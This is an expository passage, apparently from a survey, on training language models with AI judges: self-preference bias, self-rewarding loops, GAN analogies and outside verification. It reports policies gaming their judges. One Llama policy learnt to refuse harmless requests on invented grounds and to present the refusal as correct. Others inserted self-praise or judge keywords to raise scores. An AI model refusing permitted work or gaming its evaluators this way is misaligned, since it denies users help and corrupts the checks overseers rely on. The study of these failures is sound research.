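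The frozen judges then supplied rewards for three policies over up to 1,200 steps. At intervals, gpt-oss-120b scored each policy's answers to 1,000 new requests.

With judges that scored immediately, every policy ended up exploiting its judge. Most policies reached the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose and then fell. A larger judge delayed the fall and raised the peak. A KL penalty did not prevent the fall.

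Testing the judges beforehand would not have revealed the danger. The table shows each judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on a fixed set of answers (100 is perfect) and the result of training a policy on that judge.

| Judge | Agreement | Policy's final score from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, immediate score | 87.8 | Poor |
| 14B, immediate score, with written criteria | 89.7 | Poor |
| 8B, reasoning learnt by trial and error | 86.0 | Poor |
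| 4B, reasoning copied from gpt-oss-120b | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning copied from gpt-oss-120b | 89.3 | High |

The judge with the highest agreement on the fixed set led to a poor policy, and two judges with nearly equal agreement led to opposite results. A policy in training moves towards answers that its judge overrates, and these may be rare in the fixed set because its answers came from ordinary models.

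The policies in the last two rows earned high scores with bad answers. Their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. Liu and colleagues inspected more than 100 answers from one of these policies, which had started as Llama-3.1-8B, and found that it no longer did what users asked. It refused harmless requests on invented grounds and added text that presented the refusal as correct. They rewrote the instructions for gpt-oss-120b to warn against this pattern, but it still gave such answers high scores.

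The same policy also did well on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark in which another model, GPT-4.1, compares each answer with one from a fixed competitor. It won 89.6% of the comparisons in creative writing, slightly more than the much larger DeepSeek-R1, and 39.1% on a set of hard prompts. The policies that started from two Qwen models did less well. Another Llama policy, whose judge compared answers in pairs, won 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts.

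Copying the reasoning of gpt-oss-120b may have mattered so much for either of two reasons. The small judges may have copied its weaknesses along with its strengths, so that answers which fooled them also fooled the original. Or the copied reasoning may have removed the flaws that were easiest to exploit and left only those that many language models share. The result with GPT-4.1 favours the second explanation, since the judges had not learnt from that model, but the experiment can't show which is right.

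### What sharing a model adds

If separate judges also fail, a model that judges its own answers must have some additional weakness to be worse than they are. The most plausible one is that it makes the same mistakes when judging answers as when producing them.

Suppose a model makes one kind of mistake in 9% of its answers and another kind in 1%. A separate judge accepts the common mistake 10% of the time and the rare one 50% of the time, so 1.4% of all answers are wrong and pass. A self-judge might instead accept the common mistake 50% of the time and the rare one 10%, because the answers a model often writes are also the ones it rates as plausible. Then 4.6% of all answers are wrong and pass. Both judges have the same average acceptance rate across the two kinds of mistake (30%), but the self-judge rewards more than three times as many wrong answers.

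Lyu and colleagues multiply these two rates and point out that the rates can rise together, for instance when a judge accepts a format that the policy favours. They didn't test a model judging itself, so applying their result to that case is an inference.

Models may also favour their own text, whatever its quality. Panickssery and colleagues reported in 2024 that leading models could recognise their own outputs and preferred them. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) summarises that work as finding that better recognition went with stronger preference, and that fine-tuning increased both.

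A judge's bias toward its own answers is hard to measure because a good model's answers may really be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore takes the score a judge gives its own answer and subtracts a reference score that stands in for the answer's real quality.

A stricter method uses tasks with objective results. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked twelve models whether programs would pass particular tests, then ran the tests. For each judge, they compared how often it wrongly passed its own failing programs with how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. GPT-5 wrongly passed its own about 20 times as often, although 97% of its verdicts were right overall. The ratio was about 6 for gpt-oss-120b and 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two judges had ratios slightly below 1, so they showed no preference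 for their own programs. On simple formatting instructions, such as a ban on commas, GPT-5's ratio was about 1.5, which could be due to chance.

A ratio of 20 needs careful interpretation because it does not control for test difficulty or the quality of the judge. Weaker models fail easy tests as well as hard ones, and a strong judge catches the easy failures. GPT-5 fails mostly on tests it finds hard, so it would miss many of those failures no matter who wrote the program. Pombal and colleagues report that judges still favour themselves after controls for both factors.

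Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested that objection in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*. They took questions on which a model's own answer was worse than a competitor's and measured how likely the model, as judge, was to vote for its own answer anyway. Then they replaced that answer with a similarly bad one from another model and measured again. If the judge favoured its own text, it should vote for the replacement less often.

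Judges usually voted for other models' wrong answers almost as often as for their own. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained after controlling for this. On competition maths, for example, Qwen2.5-7B voted for its own wrong answers about 50% of the time and for other models' wrong answers about 40% of the time, though this rests on only 29 questions. In a rerun of the 2024 summarisation tests, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 favoured other models' inferior summaries over their own inferior ones by 18 to 23 percentage points. Some self-preference did remain on a broad multiple-choice exam, where Qwen2.5-72B favoured its own wrong answers by 19 points and Llama-3.3-70B by 23, although the equally large Llama-3.1-70B did so by only 7.

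*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on material with no writing style to recognise. Ten models each chose 20 story ingredients from the same list of 200, then rated all the selections on a seven-point scale without knowing whose they were. The average preference for a model's own selection was 0.003 points, after controlling for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluding two judges that gave nearly everything the same marks. When the selections were labelled, those labelled as the judge's own scored about 0.4 points higher than those labelled as another model's, whether or not the label was true.

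A judge's general bias toward its own text would matter less in a self-judging loop than this debate might suggest. Every rollout comes from the same model, so a uniform bonus cancels out. If a judge adds a point to all four explanations of the tides, scores of 3, 5, 2 and 4 become 4, 6, 3 and 5. GRPO's advantages stay the same, and so does the pair of answers that DPO would use. The bonus would matter in a loop that compares the model's answers with answers from another source.

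A bonus that varied between rollouts would do more damage than one that was the same for all of them. According to one account of self-preference, judges favour text they find predictable. If so, a self-judge would score the model's most typical answers highest, and its written verdicts would act partly like a confidence reward.

A model that can't solve a problem often can't recognise a wrong solution to it, whoever wrote it. Roytburg and colleagues control for this effect because they are studying narcissism, but it remains in a self-judging loop. The wrong answers in such a loop come mainly from problems the model can't reliably solve, so the 50% matters more than the 10 points left after the control. A stronger judge would recognise more of those errors, and so would a judge of equal ability that failed on different problems.

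### Tricks that work on other judges

A different judge helps only if the same tricks don't work on it, and the evidence on that is mixed. Gandhi and colleagues found that the tricks their dialogue model had learnt worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a far stronger judge than the small Qwen model used in training, but they give no figures. Liu and colleagues found that answers exploiting a 4-billion-parameter judge also misled gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1.

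A judge's size poorly predicts whether it will accept empty answers. Lyu and colleagues tested all their judges on the same 14 empty answers. A specialised verifier with half a billion parameters accepted each one on at most 0.4% of problems. A general Qwen model with 35 billion parameters accepted a single punctuation mark on 85% of problems but rejected nearly all the others.

A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is also a poor guide to whether it can be exploited. The verifier that accepted a punctuation mark as correct on 63% of problems scored 97.9% on a standard test, compared with 93.3% for the model it was built from. When the same starting policies were trained on hard problems, they exploited the verifier in all three runs and the original model in one.

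Several different judges have rewarded self-praise. Rentschler and Roberts found it in maths solutions, and Liu and colleagues found it in refusals. The Qwen Team describes another case in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a report on models that predict how a computer system will respond to a command. A language model scored the predictions, and the policy learnt to insert remarks that the operation had succeeded and every field was correct, and to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions.

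The team made three changes in response. They added a reward, with one-tenth of the total weight, from programs that check some predictions exactly. They told the judge which parts of a response had to match the real one exactly, so that praise in those parts would earn nothing. They also removed the policy's reasoning before the judge saw the prediction. The report has no measurements of how much each change helped.

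Such tricks can emerge without any change to a model's weights. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly rewrote another model's instructions to improve its score from a judge. The judge gave heavy weight to certain keywords, so the system had every explanation open with a fixed passage full of them, which raised the score but added nothing to the content. The paper likens this to the reward hacking that Pan and colleagues studied in 2024 in self-refinement, where a model revises its output in response to feedback during use.

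Tuning the judge is not a reliable fix in that setting either. The developers tuned their judge on 15 code directories until it agreed exactly with human labels 80% of the time, but on the full set of 54 code repositories it agreed 51.9% of the time.

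## Loss of signal when the judge can no longer tell answers apart

A policy that gets full marks from its judge on every answer has nothing more to learn from that judge, whether or not it deserves the marks. GANs can lose their training signal for the opposite reason, because the discriminator becomes too good at its task.

### A discriminator that is never fooled

Suppose the discriminator computes a number $a$ for each picture and converts it to a score $D = \sigma(a)$. The slope of the original generator loss, $\log(1-D)$, with respect to $a$ is $-D$, so at a score of 0.001 the slope is only $-0.001$. The generator therefore gets almost no gradient when the discriminator confidently rejects its pictures, which is when the generator has the most to learn.

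*Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017) explained why discriminators become so confident. A generator that turns 100 random numbers into a picture with 12,288 colour values can reach only a thin slice of all possible pictures. Real photographs probably occupy a thin slice too. Two such slices almost never coincide, just as two curves drawn on a sheet of paper usually meet only at isolated points. Arjovsky and Bottou proved that a perfect discriminator then exists, which can separate practically all real pictures from generated ones, however similar they look. They also proved that its score is flat around almost every picture, so its gradient there is zero.

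A trained discriminator only approximates the perfect one. If its scores and slopes differ from the perfect ones by less than $\epsilon$ in total, the generator's gradient is smaller than

$$M\,\frac{\epsilon}{1-\epsilon}$$

where $M$ limits how strongly the generator's pictures respond to its weights. At $\epsilon = 0.1$ the limit is about $0.11M$, and at $\epsilon = 0.001$ it is about $0.001M$.

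Arjovsky and Bottou trained an image GAN for 1, 10 or 25 passes through the data, froze the generator, and trained a new discriminator from scratch. The discriminator's error quickly fell towards zero, even against the generator from the longest run, which produced very good pictures. The generator's gradient shrank by up to five orders of magnitude over 4,000 discriminator updates.

Goodfellow and colleagues' replacement loss, $-\log D$, has a slope of $-(1-D)$ with respect to $a$, which stays close to −1 when the discriminator rejects a picture. But the full gradient also depends on how sharply $a$ changes with the picture, which can become large and erratic. Arjovsky and Bottou found that gradients under this loss grew and became noisier as the discriminator improved, and that the resulting updates made the pictures worse. The survey *Stabilizing Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019)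 also concludes that the replacement eases the vanishing gradient but makes training more prone to oscillate.

A perfect discriminator gives every generated picture a score of 0. A self-judge can also score every answer the same, by giving them all full marks. Low scores alone do no harm in a language-model loop, because the policy learns from differences between scores, as it did in SGALM.

### Four answers with a score of 9

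If a judge scores answers from 0 to 9 and gives all four rollouts for a prompt a 9, every reward equals the group mean, so all four GRPO advantages are 0. The same would happen if every rollout scored 2. Only a KL penalty can still change the weights on this prompt.

When scores are nearly tied, GRPO can still produce large advantages because it divides by the standard deviation. Scores of 9, 9, 9 and 8 give advantages of about 0.58 for the first three rollouts and −1.73 for the last. If the judge uses decimals and the last score is 8.99 instead, the advantages are practically the same. A judge that barely distinguishes between answers can therefore cause updates as large as those from a discerning judge, but their direction depends largely on chance.

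Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, ran into this failure with a judge that was separate from the policy. Their policy writes a plan for solving a problem, and a frozen model turns the plan into code or an answer. A program then checks the result. Half of the reward depends on whether the result passes. The other half is the judge's score for the plan, between 0 and 1, multiplied by how much the plan raises the frozen model's success rate. When they prompted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to act as the judge, it gave the top score to 573 of 600 plans.

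They proved a lemma about the extreme case. If the judge gives every plan in a group the same score $c$, the expected reward for a plan is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1+c)\,q - \tfrac{1}{2}c\,q_0$$

where $q$ is the success rate with the plan and $q_0$ the success rate without any plan. Since $q_0$ and $c$ are the same for the whole group, only $q$ affects the ranking, and the judge adds nothing to it. In tests on code, the prompted judge led to an average score of 51.5%, compared with 52.3% for training on the program's checks alone. A judge that Han and colleagues had trained to tell good plans from subtly flawed ones led to 54.9%.

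Their system still had the program's checks to rank the plans. If a self-judging loop has no other reward, a constant score gives it no way to rank answers. Having no ranking may be safer than having a misleading one. In the experiments by He and colleagues, training on 32 problems nearly stopped once the answers agreed, and those runs did not collapse.

### Two rounds on the model's own marks

Most research on how self-judged training stalls builds on *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, a paper from Meta and New York University. The researchers produced their first model by supervised training of Llama 2 70B on two sets of examples. One set had 3,200 instructions with good answers written by people. The other had 1,630 examples of judging, each with an answer, a short justification and a score out of five. A model wrote these judgments, and the researchers kept only those whose scores ranked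 the answers in the same order as people had.

Each later round starts with new prompts from a separate, fixed Llama model. The model in training writes four answers to each prompt, then scores every answer three times against criteria such as relevance and clarity. A program averages each answer's scores, pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest, and discards the pair if the two averages are equal. Training on the remaining pairs with DPO produces the next model, which writes and scores the answers in the following round.

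Only two of the paper's three iterations used the model's own scores, because the first was the supervised training. Those two had 3,964 and 6,942 pairs.

| | Supervised model | After first DPO round | After second DPO round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo (%) | 9.94 | 15.38 | 20.44 |
| Agreement with human rankings (%) | 78.7 | 80.4 | 81.7 |
| Average answer length (characters) | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
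| Accuracy on GSM8K (%) | 60.27 | 59.29 | 57.70 |

The win rates come from AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 prompts on which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. Answers more than doubled in length over the two rounds, which the researchers acknowledge may have influenced the comparisons. They also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written which, and saw the same upward trend. However, the model's performance on school maths got slightly worse.

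The model became a better judge even though the new training pairs contained no examples of grading. The researchers suggest that it became better at following instructions in general, including instructions to grade an answer. Grading examples screened against human rankings had a much larger effect, raising agreement with people from 65.1% to 78.7%, while the two rounds of self-judged training added only 3 points. The researchers expected the improvement to level off eventually, but it did not do so in either round.

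### Training the judge as well

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) reported that gains soon level off when a model trains on its own judgments. It suggested that the judge may be responsible, because training rewards the model for better answers but not directly for better judgments. A judge that falls behind may stop recognising improvements, or the policy may learn to exploit it.

Their remedy gives the model a third role as meta-judge, in which it compares its own judgments. Llama-3-8B-Instruct writes seven answers to each prompt and judges each answer 11 times. The average scores determine which two answers form a DPO pair, as before, except that the program chooses the shortest of the near-best answers and rejects the longest of the near-worst. This discourages the model from writing longer answers each round.

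The program then takes the answer whose 11 marks vary most, since the judge is least certain about it. The model compares the judgments of that answer two at a time, in both orders, because it may favour whichever comes first. The program uses the results to rate each judgment, much as chess players are rated. The highest- and lowest-rated judgments form another DPO pair, which trains the model as a judge.

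The researchers compared this with ordinary self-rewarding, using the same rule against long answers in both. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, statistically corrected for length. The original model scored 22.9%, which rose to 25.5% after supervised training on examples of grading.

| Win rate (%) | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding | 26.93 | 30.38 | 34.87 | 35.49 |
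| Meta-rewarding | 27.85 | 32.66 | 35.45 | 39.44 |

These figures are weak evidence of saturation. Self-rewarding gained 4.5 points in the third round and 0.6 in the fourth, but with 805 prompts, chance alone can move a win rate by a point or more. The timing also complicates the explanation, because meta-rewarding trained on pairs of judgments only in the first two rounds but was still almost level with self-rewarding after the third. It pulled ahead in the fourth, when both methods were training on answers alone. The earlier training of the judge may have had a delayed effect, but one round isn't enough to establish that.

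The meta-judge also shares the judge's weights. It can make the judgments more consistent with the marking scheme, but it has no outside evidence about which judgment is right.

### When the best and worst answers converge

A later explanation of the stall concerns the pairs themselves. For a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the gradient of the DPO loss is

$$-\beta\,\bigl(1-\sigma(\hat r)\bigr)\,\bigl[\nabla\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\bigr]$$

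where $\hat r$ is the quantity inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss. It measures how much more the policy favours the chosen answer over the rejected one than the reference model does.

At the start of a round, the policy and the reference model are the same, so $\hat r$ is 0 and $1-\sigma(\hat r)$ is one half for every pair. The expression in square brackets is the direction that makes the chosen answer more likely minus the direction that makes the rejected one more likely. If the two answers were identical, these directions would cancel and the gradient would be zero. If two 100-token answers share their first 90 tokens, the terms for those tokens cancel and only the last ten contribute to the gradient.

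Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* that self-rewarding moves towards this cancellation. They reason that as the model improves, even its worst answers become fairly good, so the chosen and rejected answers grow alike. They ran four rounds with Llama-3.1-8B and had GPT-4o-mini score both answers in each pair. The average gap between the scores shrank to about a ninth of its initial size. The lists of numbers that represent the two answers in Llama's last layer also became more similar.

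They support this with a theorem. If $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the representations of the two answers, then

$$\bigl\|\nabla\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\bigr\| \le K\,\|h_w-h_l\|$$

where $K$ is a finite number that depends on the pair. As the representations converge, they conclude, the gradient vanishes and training stops.

Their remedy takes the two answers in each training pair from models at different stages of training. For each prompt, the current model and the initial model write seven answers each, and the current model scores them all. The chosen answer is the current model's best. The rejected answer is the lowest-scoring of all 14, which will often come from the weaker initial model. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model, which writes seven more answers for each prompt. If the current model scores one of them above its own best, that answer becomes the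 chosen one. The current model then trains on the revised pairs.

Each round of Wang, Wang and colleagues' method trains two models, so they compared two rounds of it with four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding. On AlpacaEval 2.0, Llama-3.1-8B won 29.4% of comparisons when trained with their method and 19.7% when trained with ordinary self-rewarding. The next table gives the length-corrected win rates, with GPT-4o as the judge.

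| Win rate (%) | Before DPO | Self-rewarding | Temporal self-rewarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.99 | 3.37 | 3.41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.73 | 19.92 | 27.94 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 19.96 | 35.57 | 38.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.45 | 21.53 | 34.01 |
| Mistral-7B | 12.72 | 25.48 | 30.58 |

The benefit was large for the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models and much smaller for the largest model. The smallest model hardly improved under either method.

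### Whether similarity explains the stall

The evidence that the method works is stronger than the evidence for its explanation, that the gradient almost vanishes as the gap between scores shrinks. In the experiment where that gap shrank ninefold, ordinary self-rewarding kept improving on AlpacaEval. Its uncorrected win rate rose from 11.0% after the first round to 15.7%, 17.1% and 19.7%, and the last gain was larger than the one before. If the gradient had almost vanished, these gains should have as well. Results on two other tests are more consistent with a stall. In the last round, the score on Arena-Hard fell from 9.4 to 8.8, which is within the margin of error, and the score on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, fell from 5.74 to 5.66 out of 10. The researchers measured scores and representations but did not report the size of the gradient.

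Their theorem doesn't guarantee that the gradient vanishes either. The number $K$ can differ from pair to pair, and if it grows as the representations converge, the limit on the gradient might not shrink. The proof also treats answers as points that can move together continuously, whereas different texts always differ by at least one token. Two solutions to "What is 17 × 24?" may be identical except that one ends in 408 and the other in 398. Their representations could be very similar, but the gradient can strongly favour one number over the other.

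The same point holds for a toy policy that has one adjustable number for each possible answer and converts these numbers to probabilities with softmax. The expression in square brackets is then +1 for the chosen answer, −1 for the rejected one and 0 for all others. Its size is $\sqrt{2}$ for any two different answers, however similar in meaning or quality. In a real network, similar answers share weights, so some cancellation is likely, but how much has to be measured.

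A narrow gap in quality can also slow learning by making the judge more likely to rank a pair the wrong way round. The DPO gradient doesn't include the judge's scores, so a pair scored 5 and 4.9 has as much influence as a pair scored 5 and 1. If the judge ranks a fraction $a$ of the close pairs correctly, their average update at the start of a round is $2a-1$ times what it would be with perfect labels. That leaves 60% of the useful signal at 80% accuracy and only 10% at 55%, even though no individual gradient has become smaller.

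The remedy doesn't show which of these explanations is right, because an answer from the initial model is usually both less similar to the chosen answer and more clearly worse. Using the initial model's answers without the future model's raised the win rate to 29.1% over four rounds, almost as high as with the full method.

Changing the judge is a more informative test. Wang, Wang and colleagues ran ordinary self-rewarding, with the current model still writing both answers, but used a separate judge, the 13-billion-parameter version of AutoJ. The final AlpacaEval win rate rose from 19.7% to 28.9%, and the Arena-Hard score from 8.8 to 13.8. After correction for length, however, the AlpacaEval win rate was 19.6%, no better than when the model judged its own answers. Better labels may explain part of the improvement, but the new judge may also have encouraged longer answers.

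### Weaker training on doubtful pairs

In *CREAM*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) had already blamed unreliable labels for the diminishing gains that self-rewarding can show after several rounds in models with about 7 billion parameters. They argued that the loop forces the model to prefer one of two equally good answers, treats that preference as certain, and carries the resulting errors into the next round.

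CREAM scores an answer by how much more likely the current model makes it than a reference model does. It uses this score instead of written marks because small models often can't follow a marking scheme well. The score is close to a confidence reward, since the label favours whichever answer training has already made relatively more likely. Wang, He and colleagues prove that alternating between labelling and training converges, but the proof doesn't show that the labels are correct.

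To find doubtful labels, CREAM ranks the same answers again with the model from the previous round. Agreement between the two rankings gives a consistency rate $C$. The loss then gives weight $C$ to the current label and weight $1-C$ to the opposite label:

$$C\,L(y_w \succ y_l) + (1-C)\,L(y_l \succ y_w)$$

Here $L(y_w \succ y_l)$ is the DPO loss with $y_w as the chosen answer. The factor $1-\sigma(\hat r)$ in the gradient becomes $C-\sigma(\hat r)$. At the start of a round, when $\sigma(\hat r)$ is one half, a consistency of $C = 0.9$ gives an update 80% as large as usual, and a consistency of 0.5 gives no update. With $C = 0.9$, the push towards the chosen answer ends when $\sigma(\hat r)$ reaches 0.9, whereas ordinary DPO keeps pushing, but ever more weakly.

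On GSM8K, a Llama-3 model scored 81.7% after the third round with CREAM and 77.5% with ordinary self-rewarding. CREAM shrinks the gradient when labels are doubtful, which should worsen a stall caused by small gradients. The result is therefore evidence against vanishing gradients as the whole explanation. However, the comparison with Temporal Self-Rewarding is indirect, because the two methods use different kinds of judge and different tests.

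Consistency between the current and previous models' rankings also can't reveal an error that both models make. They are only one round of training apart, so they are likely to share many mistaken preferences. If both rank a wrong answer first, CREAM treats the label as reliable and trains on it at nearly full strength.

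## Outside checks on data and rewards

Developers need evidence from outside the training loop to expose an error that successive versions of a model share. In a GAN, this evidence comes from the real samples given to the discriminator. In a self-judging loop, a code interpreter, a proof checker or a set of expert grades can provide similar evidence. Developers can use these sources to choose training problems, reward answers or train the judge.

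### Seven runs, with and without a gate

Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, compared the effects of checking the problems and checking the answers. One Qwen3-4B-Base model acted as both proposer and solver, with a different prompt for each role. The proposer wrote a short Python function with an input and the output it expected, and the solver predicted what the function would print.

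A data gate controlled which problems entered the training set. When the gate was on, the system ran each function twice and admitted it only if it worked and gave the same output both times. When the gate was off, the system admitted every proposal in a readable format.

The solver's reward had two versions. In one, a prediction received 1 if it matched the interpreter's output and 0 otherwise. In the other, it received the share of the 16 rollouts that gave the same answer, so if 12 rollouts agreed, each received 0.75 regardless of what the function printed. The proposer's reward was 1 minus the solver's success rate over eight further attempts, so it was higher for harder problems. An attempt succeeded if it matched either the interpreter's output or the output the proposer had claimed.

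Pu and colleagues ran seven combinations on Python and repeated them on a small artificial language in which every valid expression gives exactly one integer. The table shows final accuracy.

| Gate | Proposer scored against | Solver rewarded for matching | Python | Integer language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Interpreter | Interpreter | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Interpreter | Other rollouts | 0.67 | 0.63 |
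| On | Its own claim | Other rollouts | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Interpreter | Interpreter | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Its own claim | Interpreter | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Interpreter | Other rollouts | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Its own claim | Other rollouts | 0.007 | 0.18 |
| Before training | | | 0.14 | 0.53 |

On Python, every run with the gate improved greatly, while every run without it ended below 0.01. With the gate on, replacing the interpreter's answers with agreement among rollouts lowered the score by only about four points. The runs split the same way on two related tests, inferring a function's input from its output and writing code. Pu and colleagues report no repeat runs, so the small differences among the gated runs may be due to chance, but the gap between 0.67 and 0.01 is too large to be accidental.

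### How the ungated runs failed

When the solver was rewarded for agreement, the gap between reward and accuracy on Python reached about 1 within roughly 200 steps. Nearly all rollouts agreed but almost none were right, so there was no signal to correct the model.

Pu and colleagues argue that bad problems earn high rewards, and so have a lot of influence, because agreement is easiest on ambiguous problems. Suppose a function prints a random number. Tracing the code carefully doesn't reveal the output, so no rollout can work out the correct answer, and all 16 can settle on a stock reply such as 0. If the function prints 17 × 24 instead, some rollouts will reach 408 and break the agreement on 0. The solver then gets a higher reward on the random function than on the sound one.

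Rewarding the solver for matching the interpreter's output failed on Python for a different reason. Python can print a set of words in a different order each time it starts, so a solver that lists the right words may still miss the recorded order. The proposer gets a higher reward when the solver fails, which favours functions that print sets. As these functions filled the training data, the interpreter's output stopped being a useful guide to whether the solver was right.

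The integer language rules out this second problem. Its expressions combine two whole-number variables using 15 operators, such as addition, maximum and if-then-else. Without the gate, the two runs that rewarded the interpreter's answer ended at 0.50 and 0.58, close to the starting accuracy of 0.53. With 150 test problems, chance alone can move a score by about 0.04, so neither run collapsed or clearly improved. The two runs that rewarded agreement collapsed. Even in this language, a proposal can lack a right answer, for instance because it divides by zero, and the gate would have removed it.

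Pu and colleagues also report what they call the Grounded Proposer Paradox. When the solver was rewarded for agreement and the gate was off, the Python run collapsed sooner if the proposer was scored against the interpreter than if it was scored against its own claims. They attribute this to the proposer's access to the truth, which led it to write clean, well-structured functions on which the solver's answers converged quickly. The true outputs affected only the proposer's reward, so nothing made the solver converge on them.

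This explanation is hard to reconcile with the claim that agreement is easiest on ambiguous problems. They could both be true if consensus first forms on clean functions and then earns the most reward on ambiguous ones, but the experiments don't separate the two effects. The paradox also rests on a single pair of runs. On the integer language, the run with the better-informed proposer ended with higher accuracy, 0.38 against 0.18.

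### What the gate does not settle

Pu and colleagues conclude that the stability of self-play depends on the data, not the reward. But their gate runs code, so every successful Python run had an outside check on each new problem. They also claim that no reward is enough without the gate, but on the integer language, rewarding the interpreter's answer was enough to prevent collapse.

More surprisingly, the model learnt well when the outside check covered only the problems, with accuracy rising from 0.14 to 0.67. In that run, the interpreter established that each function had a definite output, but neither role's reward depended on what that output was.

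However, well-posed problems don't always prevent collapse. The maths problems in DAPO all have definite answers, but majority-vote training on them still collapsed. He et al. found that Qwen3-4B-Base, the model in the gate experiments, collapsed sooner on DAPO than the smaller Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

The gated runs may have lasted because they trained on fewer distinct problems, though nobody has tested this explanation. They ran for at most 700 steps with eight problems per step. Late in training with the strict gate, fewer than 1% of proposals entered the training set, so the solver mostly trained on old problems. In the DAPO subset experiments, small sets of repeated problems were also the safe ones.

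The shortage of new problems also limited learning. When the interpreter supplied both rewards, accuracy rose quickly for about 160 steps, then more slowly until about step 440 as the solver reused old problems, and then stopped rising. Pu and colleagues attribute the shortage mainly to the narrow range of difficulty that suits the solver, and suggest occasionally adding outside problems. Loosening the gate did not help, even after the model had trained safely for 150 steps.

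### Checking every solution

Checking the solutions can make it unnecessary to check the problems separately. In *Propose, Solve, Verify*, Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write Rust programs together with proofs that they work. Each problem is a formal specification, which states mathematically what inputs a program may receive and what must be true of its output. A tool called Verus tries to prove that the program meets the specification for every permitted input. Ordinary tests cover only a few inputs, so a sorting program could pass them by storing the expected outputs.

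In each round, the solver attempts every problem ten times. The training set includes at most one verified solution per problem, and the original model trains on that set to become the next solver. The proposer's weights stay fixed. Its prompt contains earlier problems labelled by how often the solver succeeded, and it learns from these examples to write new problems at a requested difficulty.

Wilf and colleagues then removed the check and trained on every solution. The table gives the percentage of single attempts that Verus accepts on three sets of programming problems, averaged over five random seeds. The last row gives the results of training on verified solutions without any new problems.

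| Training | Dafny2Verus | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| New problems, verified solutions | 65.6 | 25.3 | 16.2 |
| New problems, unverified solutions | 31.8 | 11.3 | 7.8 |
| Original problems, verified solutions | 34.5 | 11.0 | 11.0 |

Without verification, the success rate fell by about half on all three sets and was no better overall than with the original problems alone. The model therefore did not clearly benefit from writing its own problems unless something checked its solutions.

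Checking that the proposed specifications were valid before passing them to the solver did not change accuracy. An invalid specification has no verified solution, so it could never enter the training set. However, only 47.7% of the specifications were valid, and without the check the solver used 2.1 times as much computation.

This filter does a similar job to the gate in the Python experiments, where removing the gate was disastrous. Verus rejects every solution to a broken problem, but the Python solver could still earn a reward on an ambiguous function by matching the recorded output by luck or by agreeing with its other rollouts. A loop therefore needs an outside check on either the problem or the answer before it updates the weights.

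Verus guarantees only that a program meets its specification. If the specification requires a sorted list but doesn't require it to contain the original elements, a program that returns an empty list passes. Verus can also fail to verify a correct program. Wilf and colleagues avoided GRPO because it would make the model less likely to write such a program, whereas their method only leaves the program out of the training data.

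Other tasks also have checks that take little compute. The LADDER system, for example, practises finding integrals. Finding a formula for an integral can be hard, but a program can test a proposed answer numerically at a few points.

### When checking is easier than solving

Even without an outside program, a model may judge its own answers well if checking them is much easier than finding them. He et al. tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver must combine given numbers to reach a target. Given 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 36, the solver could write (5 + 7) × 3. The judge only has to confirm that the expression uses each number once and equals 36.

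They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 such puzzles, with the model's own true-or-false verdict as the reward. Both models were more accurate on new puzzles than when trained with a confidence reward. The share of rewards that matched the truth fell to a low near step 200, which He and colleagues attribute to the policy exploiting the judge. It then recovered and settled above 0.5, while the solver's true success rate kept rising.

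The recovery doesn't by itself show that the judge improved. A judge that approved every answer would be right as often as the solver, so its accuracy would rise whenever the solver's did. The rising success rate is better evidence, because such a judge would give every rollout zero advantage. The verdicts must therefore still have separated good answers from bad ones often enough to be useful.

The result also depended on the model and the prompt. Qwen3-1.7B-Base learnt only with the more detailed of two judging prompts. A version already trained to follow instructions started above 60% accuracy and rose past 80% with either prompt.

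He and colleagues group this method with external rewards such as compilers and proof checkers, whose reliability doesn't depend on the model. The comparison fits the task better than the judge, because arithmetic stays the same during training while the judge's weights change with every update.

### Judges that learn from experts

Mathematical proofs are much harder to check than Countdown expressions. A proof has no final number to compare with an answer key, and a model may miss a gap in its own reasoning. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) therefore began by training a judge on proofs marked by experts.

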